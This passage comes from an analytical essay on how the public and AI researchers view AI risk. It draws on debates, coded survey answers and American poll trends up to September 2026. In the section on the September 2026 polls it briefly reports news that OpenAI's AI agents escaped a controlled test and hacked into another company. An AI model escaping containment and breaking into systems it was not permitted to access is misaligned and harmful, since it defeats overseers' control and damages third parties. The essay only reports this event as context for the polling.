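Both sides also draw on the same articles. The study that found the drop in freelance work also appears in the rebuttals, because it found that the pay employers offered for the automatable jobs rose by 5.7%. Both findings can be true, since the remaining jobs could demand more skill and pay better, but higher pay doesn't help a writer who can't find work. Both sides also use an article on creative work, which raises both the fear that machines will crowd out artists and the hope that more people will be able to make art.

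The Utah brief is only one set of arguments, and other teams may well have built their cases on extinction. In 2026 a university motion proposed breaking up technology companies to reduce existential risk, which made the subject hard for debaters to avoid. Supporters can argue that smaller companies would have less money for giant training runs and less influence over governments. Opponents can reply that more companies would mean a faster race and more laboratories for regulators to watch. Speakers on either side can agree that the risk is real.

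### Speaking for a side

I'm a Scientist's *Will the benefits of AI outweigh its risks?* (2024), a kit for British classrooms, assigns sides by giving pupils characters to play. The kit has eight characters, but a teacher who wants a smaller debate can use four, two on each side. The even split in the smaller debate therefore doesn't show what the pupils themselves think of AI.

Adults can also be asked to argue for a view they don't hold. The organisers of an evening at the Arts Club asked one speaker to argue that AI poses an existential threat. Lane admits in *Will AI destroy the human race?* that this was not really the speaker's own view, which a recording of the speech would not reveal. The speaker thought AI carried risks, as any new technology does.

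In November 2019, IBM's Project Debater, an AI program, gave the opening speeches for both sides of a Cambridge Union debate on the motion that AI will bring more harm than good (Kahn, 2019, *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*). *Debating Project Debater*, an account by one of the human speakers, says the program condensed each opening from more than 500 arguments submitted by the public. Those submissions would be better evidence of lay opinion than the speeches, although people may have sent in arguments they thought clever as well as ones they believed.

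Speakers who choose their side can be hard to classify as well. Open to Debate's *Do The Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence Outweigh Its Blessings?* records that the internet entrepreneur Andrew Keen took part in two debates on AI and automation in the American series, then called Intelligence Squared. In 2016 he argued that people should not trust the promise of AI. In 2018 he opposed the motion "Automation Will Crash Democracy", and his side argued that fears of economic displacement were exaggerated. Keen may have been consistent, since someone can distrust AI companies and still expect democracy to survive them, but a tally of speeches would count him as worried in 2016 and reassuring in 2018.

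### New York, 2016

The motion in Keen's 2016 debate was "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". His partner was Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who worked at Microsoft and had helped sell a machine-vision company to Google. In the transcript from Open to Debate, Lanier praises AI research and objects only to the stories people attach to it. He argues that if a drone kills the wrong people, it makes no difference whether an intelligent program chose badly or the machine malfunctioned, and that what matters is whether people can use the technology responsibly.

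Lanier also thought that these stories could put people out of work. Translation software learns from examples by millions of human translators, most of whom don't know they contributed. If everyone pretends that the software is an independent mind, nobody thinks of paying the translators. His remedy was to recognise people for the work that AI depends on.

The other side argued that AI could extend human life and help solve complex social problems. The sociologist James Hughes believed that technology could make people smarter, happier and longer-lived. Martine Rothblatt, who founded a satellite radio company and had commissioned a robot copy of her wife, expected conscious machines in about 30 years. The benefits could be large, but a listener who distrusted the companies developing AI would still want to know who would receive them.

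In this series, audience members vote for, against or undecided before the debate and again afterwards, and the side whose share rises by more percentage points wins. A team can therefore win even if most of the room still disagrees with it. The wording of this motion also complicated the vote, because anyone who trusted AI had to vote against not trusting it, and the moderator warned the audience to be careful.

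Other clubs vote only once, which records the room's final opinion but not whether the speeches changed it. At the Cambridge Union in June 2018, Chevening scholars, who study in Britain on government scholarships, debated a motion about fearing advances in AI. The Sylvans, a debating club, debated the same motion on the same day and narrowly defeated it, according to Sylvans' *June 2018* (2018).

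### Toronto, 2023

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held the best-known public debate about AI risk on 22 June 2023, about three weeks after the extinction statement. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

Bengio said he had long thought superhuman AI was far away, but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Tegmark argued that even a 10% chance of disaster would be high enough to act on. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible but argued, as he had in 2019, that people would not be stupid enough to build a version they couldn't control. He also said that if criminals used AI, law-abiding people would have better AI to stop them. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was still far off and that talk of extinction distracted people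 from harms already happening. She added that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people wanted.

LeCun's case depended on trusting developers, while Mitchell's mainly combined the not-yet and other-priorities arguments. They disagreed about whether superhuman AI was achievable in the foreseeable future, so a listener could reject half of what they said and still vote with them. LeCun's case was weak in that it needed every capable developer to be careful, not just most of them. Mitchell's was open to a reply made in the discussion under the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, that a machine might understand what people want without caring about it.

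Bengio joined that discussion to correct the post, which had given 10% to 50% as his estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe. He explained that the range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. People could not load the page for the second vote, so the moderator asked for a show of hands. A result of 61% to 39% appeared briefly on the screen without explanation, and many people took it to be final. The organisers collected votes by email afterwards and published the count. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of three percentage points against the motion, which would leave support at 64%.

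The six-point fall therefore came from a figure that appeared during a fault and may have covered only a few votes. The three-point fall is the organisers' final result and the better number to use. The blog post *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a four-point gain for LeCun and Mitchell, perhaps from an earlier count or rounding.

Even the final result is uncertain, because the people who answered the email may not have been typical of those who voted in the hall. The Soho Forum, a debating series in New York, avoids this problem by counting only people who vote both times. Epstein concedes in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that people can still game such a system, for example by pretending to be undecided at first and then "converting" to the side they already supported.

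Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, which confuses the net change with the number of people who switched. Suppose that the same fraction, *s*, of each side changed its mind. Support would go from 67% to 67 − 67*s* + 33*s*, or 67 − 34*s*. Support ended at 64%, so *s* would be about 0.09. About 6% of the audience would have left the majority and 3% would have joined it, so roughly 9% would have switched.

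By the same calculation, LeCun and Mitchell's victory is weak evidence that they argued better. If each team had won over the same share of the other's supporters, the side that started with more supporters would still have lost more people. The swing was also small for a Munk debate. In November 2022, a Munk audience moved 19 points towards distrusting the mainstream media. A controlled experiment could isolate the effect of the arguments by comparing people who heard them with similar people who did not.

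The starting figure of 67% is just as easy to over-interpret. It comes from people who had bought tickets to a debate about AI in Toronto and who voted before any speaker had explained what an existential threat was. Some may have meant that extinction was likely, and others only that it was possible or that AI made them uneasy.

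## What reasons do people give in their own words?

The audience in Toronto voted on whether AI was an existential threat, but nobody asked them to explain their votes. Since 2019, researchers have collected written or spoken views of AI from roughly 100,000 people, most of them in one project. Few of these people bring up extinction, although many more people call it a serious risk when a pollster mentions it first.

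### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in 2023 that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. It then showed the statement to 1,101 other Americans, whom it recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. This time it also asked them to explain their answers. In the new sample 31.2% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of 342 people who did. (CAIS is short for the Center for AI Safety.)

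| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | People (approx.) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | 123 | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | 80 | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown." |
| Not yet | 21.6% | 74 | "Any such risk is years, decades, if not a century off." |
| Control | 8.8% | 30 | "It will only do as programed." |
| Benefits | 8.8% | 30 | "I think AI technology should be embraced." |
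| Not capable | 5% | 17 | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness." |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| Not physical | 0.6% | 2 | AI has no body with which to kill anyone (paraphrased) |

One researcher, Lance Bush, coded the answers, and another, David Moss, then reviewed and recoded them. An answer could count under several themes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The coding covered what people had written, not what it might imply. For example, someone who wrote that AI was nothing to worry about presumably didn't expect it to cause extinction, but Bush and Moss wouldn't have counted that answer under "not extinction" because it doesn't mention extinction.

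Many answers contain more than one argument. One person wrote that "climate change is a closer problem. AI being that powerful is a ways off". Under these rules, the first sentence counts as "other priorities" and the second as "not yet". About 27 people combined those two themes, more than combined any other pair.

Another respondent thought takeover scenarios were exaggerated because AI would need a physical presence, and added that companies clearly control what their AI does, since they can filter out illegal or sexual content. Rethink Priorities lists this answer under both "control" and "not physical." The point about companies is also an argument that developers are competent, but the coders had no separate theme for that. They had no theme for regulation either, so they also put a respondent who was reassured "as long as AI is being regulated" under "control."

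The study therefore can't show exactly how many people trusted companies or governments to handle the danger. Probably few did, since only about 30 people gave reasons in the "control" category, and most of them seem to have thought that AI is inherently controllable. But the question may have discouraged such answers. Someone who trusts governments to deal with AI can easily agree that governments should make it a priority, and Rethink Priorities did not code the reasons of people who agreed.

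The benefits theme is the hardest to interpret. It includes people who thought AI would do more good than harm, people who thought it might help humanity survive, and people who just disliked pessimism. One answer lists automation, better decisions, healthcare, innovation and economic growth in smooth, general terms and never mentions extinction. It reads as if a chatbot wrote it. Nobody can prove that from the text, but chatbot-written answers are an obvious problem for surveys that pay people online to write out their opinions.

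### How the statement shaped the objections

The extinction statement calls for reducing the risk from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Many people who disagreed wrote that AI was less serious than nuclear war, or that comparing the two was unfair or extreme.

The word "alongside" could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same broad class, or only that it should be somewhere on the list. Someone who thinks AI deserves a tenth of the attention that nuclear war gets could agree on the third reading and disagree on the first. Several of those who disagreed said that the risks of AI were worth considering. They were objecting to the ranking, and might well support a law on AI safety.

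But the wording can't explain all of the 36%, because respondents often cited climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. One expected environmental change to make humans extinct "way way sooner" than AI could. Among people below the median age of 30, 43.3% put other problems first, compared with 27.8% of those above it. Rethink Priorities had not predicted this difference and cautions that it needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

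To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove pandemics and nuclear war from the statement for half of the sample. If a third of those who disagreed with the shorter version still put other problems first, the objection would reflect people's real priorities. If that share fell sharply, the objection would mostly reflect the wording. Rethink Priorities proposed testing messages in this way.

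The second most common theme, "not extinction," barely explains why people disagreed. When asked why they rejected a warning about extinction, most people in this group replied that AI wouldn't cause it. Some were still worried about other harms from AI, such as governments using it against their own citizens.

People who wrote "not yet" gave more detail. One couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. Another had written a school or college paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that everyone was still here 39 years later. Rethink Priorities noticed that many respondents concluded "so we needn't worry now" from "AI can't do this now", without explaining why there would be time to react later.

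The respondents also disagreed widely about dates. One saw no threat within the next century, while another thought AI might reach a worrying level "in a few years" but said it was only rewriting information at the time. By late 2026, a few years had passed, and AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. It would be useful to ask the second respondent again. Someone who was unworried only because AI was weak should have changed their mind by now, and someone who has found a new reason instead was probably relying on something else from the start.

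Rethink Priorities also raises this problem, and adds that people with several reasons may write down only one, so refuting it won't necessarily persuade them. The sample was also young, with an average age of 33.6, and the researchers did not weight it to match the population. The percentages are a good guide to which objections are common, but not to exactly how common each one is among Americans.

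### Answers from before ChatGPT

Questions in earlier surveys were vaguer, because fewer people had an opinion about extinction to explain. When Cave and colleagues asked British people how they would describe AI to a friend, 7.7% expressed some anxiety without being asked how they felt. Robots were common in the answers, but only 14 of the 622 people explicitly mentioned fiction, and only two named *The Terminator*.

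In the British survey, respondents who thought that none of eight predictions about AI would affect them in their lifetime had to explain why. Of the 58 answers, 48% were about age, a reason that op-ed writers seldom give. The people who gave it were 72 on average. Expecting to die before the predictions come true may reassure them, but it doesn't imply that AI is safe for younger people.

In July 2019, researchers from Google and the polling company Ipsos asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings or emotions came to mind when they heard the phrase "Artificial Intelligence". Coders labelled the answers with 92 detailed codes, and the researchers sorted the most distinctive of these into the four groups that give the paper its title, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021). A person who felt both fear and excitement counted in both the Worrying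 and Exciting groups.

| Country | Exciting | Useful | Worrying | Futuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15% | 7% | 30% | 19% |
| France | 10% | 11% | 31% | 20% |
| South Korea | 6% | 19% | 14% | 38% |
| Brazil | 23% | 14% | 21% | 34% |
| India | 36% | 18% | 9% | 24% |
| Nigeria | 25% | 11% | 11% | 19% |

Australians and Canadians answered much like Americans. South Koreans mentioned home automation and digital assistants more often, which suggests they thought of AI as an ordinary convenience. The Indian and Nigerian figures need more caution because the online panels there overrepresented city dwellers. Kelley and colleagues add that people on Indian panels are known for giving answers they think will please.

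The groups are too broad to show how many people feared extinction. "Worrying" includes everything from intrusive advertising and lost jobs to machines taking over. "Skynet or Terminator" was coded as futuristic, alongside aliens and automation, so someone who wrote only "Terminator" would have counted as futuristic and not as worried, even if they had extinction in mind.

In November 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 10,260 Americans whether AI made them more concerned or more excited, and why. This was a year before most people had used a chatbot. According to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022), those who were mainly concerned mentioned lost jobs, surveillance and hacking, and a lack of human connection. Those who were mainly excited said that AI saved time, improved life or was inevitable progress.

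### What worries people now

In June 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. When asked for their main reason, 27% of this group said that AI would erode human abilities and connections. One woman argued that people build their character by overcoming hardships, and that many will take the easier path if AI offers it. A teacher feared that children would hand their curiosity and problem-solving over to machines.

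Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, 17% doubted that people could control AI, and 11% feared criminals and other ill-intentioned users. The 17% were not all worried that a machine would seize power. The man Pew quotes to illustrate this theme expected society to be "too slow to regulate and control AI", which is mainly a complaint about governments.

Job loss was a prominent concern in 2021 but is not among the four themes Pew describes. This doesn't show that people had stopped worrying about work, because the earlier question was about concern and excitement, while the later one was about risks to society. The group giving reasons may also have changed, since the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). People who became concerned after trying a chatbot may have different reasons from those who were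 concerned before chatbots existed. Still, the fear that children will let machines think for them makes more sense now that children can use chatbots to write their homework.

Pew also asked people who rated the risks of AI as low to explain why, but they were only 6% of Americans, too few to analyse. In 2023, 26% had rejected the extinction statement. The surveys were two years apart and used different questions, but the gap fits the impression from the answers to Rethink Priorities' survey that many people who dismiss extinction worry about other AI risks.

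The largest collection of answers comes from an AI company. In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of Claude to an interview conducted by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. After asking what they wanted from AI, the interviewer asked how its development might go against their wishes or values. Claude then sorted the answers, and one person could count under several concerns. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* gives these shares:

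| Concern | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Poor laws and oversight | 14.7% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Malicious use | 13% |
| AI that is too restricted | 11.7% |
| Existential risk | 6.7% |

More people complained that AI was too restricted than mentioned existential risk, which is not surprising because everyone in the sample had found an AI product worth using and was talking to that product about its faults. The sample leaves out people who refuse to use AI, who might fear it most. The project is therefore weak evidence about the general public, but good evidence about what regular users have noticed. Of those who worried that unreliable AI would lead to bad decisions, 79% had experienced the problem themselves, whereas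 fears of losing a job to AI were mostly about the future.

Anthropic may also have counted some answers about existential risk under autonomy, a category that was three times as common. It defined existential risk as AI that escapes control, works against humanity or threatens extinction, and put worries about people becoming passive and AI making decisions without oversight under autonomy. But someone who expects humanity to gradually hand over its decisions and never get them back is also describing an existential risk.

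About 11% of the users had no concerns. They tended to compare AI to electricity or the internet, or to trust that people would adapt and solve any problems. The share with no concerns was 18% in sub-Saharan Africa and 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that AI may be less visible at work in poorer countries, and that losing a job to AI feels abstract to people with more immediate money problems.

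### Do AI researchers worry about the same things?

Researchers at University College London asked a similar question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, they emailed nearly 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers. One of their questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was the greatest worry for 3.4%.

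This is close to what Claude users said, allowing for the difference in the questions. The average Claude user raised 2.3 concerns, so existential risk made up about 3% of all concerns mentioned. Researchers and the public also agree about much else. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of harms that Britain's Office for National Statistics had shown the public in 2023, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service.

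O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy. They are right that researchers' worries are varied, since no topic reached 11%. But the figure for existential risk is low partly because of how they divided the answers among 51 codes. "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" counted as existential risk, but an answer about the eventual disempowerment of humans went under "disempowerment" (1%), and one about being unprepared for AGI went under "safety" (1.6%). Alignment and control (4%) and advanced AI (2%) also had their own codes.

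Together these five codes cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could have up to three codes. That total would exceed malicious use alone, but the fair comparison is with all the answers about malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which together made up nearly 25%. Bad use of AI leads whether the categories on both sides are merged or kept separate. Karanam, who read the answers as the team's main coder, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

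Researchers' worries about AI varied with their expectations. About half agreed that AGI was inevitable, and of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry and 2% named hype. Among those who did not think AGI was inevitable, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype. Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey. The paper appeared in 2026, but the survey took place in mid-2024, well before AI was leading a substantial share of the research at any company.

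### Why does "what worries you most" give a low figure?

Asking people what worries them most can give very different results from asking how concerned they are about a particular risk, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 100 people all rate their worry about lost jobs at 8 out of 10 and their worry about extinction at 6. If a pollster asks what worries them most, they all say jobs and nobody says extinction. If the pollster instead asks how concerned they are about extinction and counts 5 or more as concerned, all 100 are counted as concerned.

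The first question measures salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The second measures whether they accept that something is a danger at all. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that ask researchers for the probability of extinction, because this imposes one way of thinking about risk and hides people's uncertainty. The complaint is reasonable, but their own question records only each respondent's greatest worry. A researcher who saw a 10% chance of extinction and was certain that criminals would misuse AI could honestly have answered "criminals".

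An open question also captures only the worries that come to mind while people are answering, whereas a pollster who names a danger reminds them of it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and weighted the results to match the population. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). Only 9% named AI or robots, about as many as named natural disasters.

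The polling company YouGov had asked the British a similar question in 2023, but let them choose up to three causes from a list. About 17% chose AI, nearly twice the share in Rethink Priorities' survey. The difference is striking because YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, while most of Rethink Priorities' respondents filled in all three, which should make YouGov's figures lower. Its figure for climate change was lower, at 38%.

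American figures differ even more. When another group, the Existential Risk Observatory, asked Americans to name the three most likely causes of extinction without giving them a list, about 7% included AI. Yet 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Most of those who agreed would presumably not have raised the subject themselves. Agreeing is also easier than naming AI, since people can think the risk deserves attention without thinking AI is one of the three most likely causes.

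Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for why more people choose AI from a list of possible causes of extinction than name it unprompted. People may not think of AI until someone suggests it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a pollster's list reassures them that it is a respectable answer. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If embarrassment is holding people back, the number who name AI unprompted could rise quickly once public figures discuss extinction openly, even if no one becomes more afraid of AI.

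## How much has public worry grown?

In 2015, 44% of Americans were worried that AI could one day pose a risk to the existence of the human race. In September 2026, 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. The 29-percentage-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much fear of extinction grew, because different pollsters asked different questions, and people's answers can depend heavily on the wording.

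Answers usually changed much less when pollsters repeated a question in the same words. Between 2015 and 2023, Americans grew more afraid that AI threatens human existence, but they were no more afraid in spring 2026 than in spring 2023. Their expectation that AI would destroy jobs stayed level until 2023 and then rose.

### Questions asked more than once

Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, points out that comparable opinion data on AI is rare. Some of the best comes from four American poll series. Monmouth University (2023) and YouGov (2023) asked about AI ending humanity, while Pew Research Center (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll asked about AI in daily life.

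| Pollster | Answer counted | Results | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | Very or somewhat worried that AI could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence | 2015: 44%; January 2023: 55% | 805 in 2023 |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | April 2023: 46%; November 2023: 43%; late 2024: 36%; June 2025: 43%; spring 2026: 45% | 20,810 in April 2023, then between 1,099 and 1,989 |
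| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 2021: 37%; December 2022: 38%; 2023: 52%; 2024: 51%; 2025: 50%; June 2026: 52% | 10,260 in 2021, 3,488 in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | April 2025: 44%; March 2026: 55%; September 2026: 53% | 1,397 in March 2026 |

Monmouth's is the only one of these series that starts before 2021. It shows a clear rise, but it has only two measurements, eight years apart, so we can't tell when worry rose. The second poll took place about two months after ChatGPT's release, when 60% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT or something like it, according to AI Impacts' list of surveys. The rise may have been gradual, or most of it may have come in those two months.

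Monmouth also repeated a question that the firm Cambridge Reports had asked in 1987 about whether AI would do more harm or more good. In 1987, 39% of Americans expected more harm and 20% expected more good, according to Monmouth University's 2015 release. In 2023, the share expecting more harm was almost unchanged at 41%, but the share expecting more good had fallen by more than half, to 9%.

YouGov's first measurement came 12 days after the pause letter, so it may have caught a temporary peak. By late 2024 the share who were concerned had fallen ten points, to the 36% that MarketingProfs reported. YouGov (2025) then found a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) put the figure at 45% in a survey that ended on 2 April. Two polls of about 1,100 people can easily differ by five points by chance. The fall and recovery are too large to be chance, but the one-point difference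 between the first and last results is too small to indicate a change.

The question about the end of the human race was worded identically in April 2023 and 2026, but its placement differed. In April 2023 it was the last of three questions. In 2026 it followed a long list of possible harms, including deepfakes, surveillance and harmful weapons. People who have just considered those harms may be more ready to say that they are concerned about extinction too. If so, the 2026 figure would be inflated relative to April 2023, though the recovery since 2024 could still be real.

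Nearly all of the increase in Pew's series came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share who were mainly concerned jumped from 38% to 52%. Those months included ChatGPT's rapid spread, the pause letter and the extinction statement. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by five. Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, introducing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, but this matters little because the jump came later.

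Quinnipiac's series seems to show something more alarming, an 11-point rise in less than a year. But it starts in April 2025, when worry was low. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Anyone who started measuring in 2025 would have seen a steep climb, and anyone who started in 2023 would have seen no change. Part of Quinnipiac's increase was therefore probably a return to an earlier level. (Gallup's figures are lower partly because it lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did in 2026.)

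### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

Monmouth found that 73% of Americans in 2023 thought machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, basically the same as in 2015. Since then, three pollsters have found Americans growing gloomier about the overall number of jobs:

- According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.
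- Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, recorded a rise from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.
- Quinnipiac University Poll found the largest increase, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

People are much less worried about their own jobs, and those who say AI will take jobs are often predicting that other people will lose theirs. In July 2023, 35% of American workers told YouGov they were concerned that AI might take their job or cut their hours or pay. In spring 2026, 36% did. Quinnipiac found more growth on a similar question. The share of workers concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30% in a year.

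The share of workers telling YouGov that they expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry was 48% in August 2024, 31% in June 2025 and 41% in spring 2026. Comparing only two of these polls could suggest that the fear was falling or rising sharply, depending on which two were chosen, so two measurements are not a reliable guide to the trend.

There is less survey data on worry about misuse. The share of Americans who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, which are fake videos and recordings made with AI, rose from 58% in March 2025 to 63% in June and was still 63% the following spring. In that last survey, 44% were very concerned about AI creating harmful weapons and 39% about it helping criminals. Research!America (2026) covers a broader mix of fears. Since 2020, it has asked people to choose between AI's potential to improve life and its risks to their jobs, privacy and data,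 and the share choosing the risks has grown.

Loss of control is harder still to follow over time, because the questions about extinction don't specify how AI would cause it. A respondent might be thinking of a rogue machine or of a terrorist with an engineered virus. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Anyone who feared both had to pick one, so more than a third may have feared autonomous agents. Even a third is a lot for a danger that few people bring up unprompted. Quinnipiac would have to ask again to show whether the balance is shifting.

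### The polls of September 2026

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI that month, after a run of alarming news. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) recounts these events and reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) explains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the call, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

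The first poll, for the news site Politico, took place on 13–15 September. Of 2,064 adults, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate, according to Anadolu Agency. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. Later that week CBS News reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but were optimistic about scientific advances. Quinnipiac's figure of 73% followed at the end of the month. It combined the 38% who were very concerned about a threat to human survival with the 35% who were somewhat concerned.

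Polls also asked about the speed of AI development. In a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange reports, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. In Politico's poll, 48% preferred to pause because AI was already "good enough", while 31% preferred to build more advanced systems.

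The few comparisons with earlier polls give only weak support for the idea that the news caused the worry. The share expecting more harm than good in daily life was two points lower in Quinnipiac's September poll than in March. In September, 39% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since the question was first asked in March. But that was up only from 36% in August, and the September poll had a margin of error of three points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already found in February that 63% thought so, nearly the same as the later figure. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, so the similar figures can't prove that opinion stood still, but they don't suggest a sudden change either.

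None of these comparisons is about extinction, the subject of the most alarming news. People may have become more afraid that AI will kill everyone without changing their minds about whether it is useful at home. The best test would be for YouGov to repeat its question about the end of the human race, which it last asked before the summer's incidents. A figure well above 45% would be good evidence of an increase, though it wouldn't show which event caused it. Arguments over data centres were also prominent that autumn, with elections due in November. People who disliked AI for one reason may have become more willing to believe other bad things about it.

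The timing of the polls may also exaggerate the change. News organisations are more likely to commission a question about AI destroying humanity when the subject is in the news. The result then looks like a new fear, even if people would have answered similarly a year earlier.

### Why the figures don't form one line

Suppose someone believes there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. If a pollster asks whether they are concerned, they say yes, because a 5% chance of everyone dying is terrible. If asked whether it is likely, they say no. If asked to rate the risk, they might call it moderate because of what is at stake, or small because it probably won't happen. In a country where everyone shared this opinion, 100% would say they were concerned, nobody would say extinction was likely, and the share seeing "a moderate risk or more" could be almost anything. A graph that plotted these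 answers as a single trend would show large swings even if nobody had changed their mind.

Two questions that both use the word "concerned" can produce results almost as far apart. In spring 2026, 45% of YouGov's respondents were concerned that AI *will* cause the end of the human race. In September, 73% of Quinnipiac's were concerned that future AI systems *could potentially* threaten human survival, which is an easier thing to be concerned about. YouGov also let people say they weren't sure, and 18% did, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving out the unsure would raise YouGov's figure to 54%, closing about a third of the gap. The wording, the method and the events of the summer could all have contributed to the rest.

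Another YouGov result is a reason not to take such figures too literally. In a separate 2026 survey, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, four points lower than the figure for AI. Since AI is a technology, the figure for "a technology" should be at least as high. Chance could account for the difference, or the word "AI" may bring to mind films and headlines that "a technology" does not.

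### Who worries most?

American women worry about AI more than men do. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 87% of women and 73% of men were very or somewhat concerned about it. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to be concerned (89% to 78%), and the gap was wider for those who were very concerned (49% to 28%).

The parties differ less about AI than about most political subjects. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, finds the lack of polarisation striking. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain of it.

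This agreement may be weakening on the question of speed. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the Associated Press poll in late September, about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought so. By then Trump had dismissed the warnings about extinction and opposed a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. But different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the gap may have widened less than it appears to have.

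Age has produced the biggest surprise. These are the shares in each group who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

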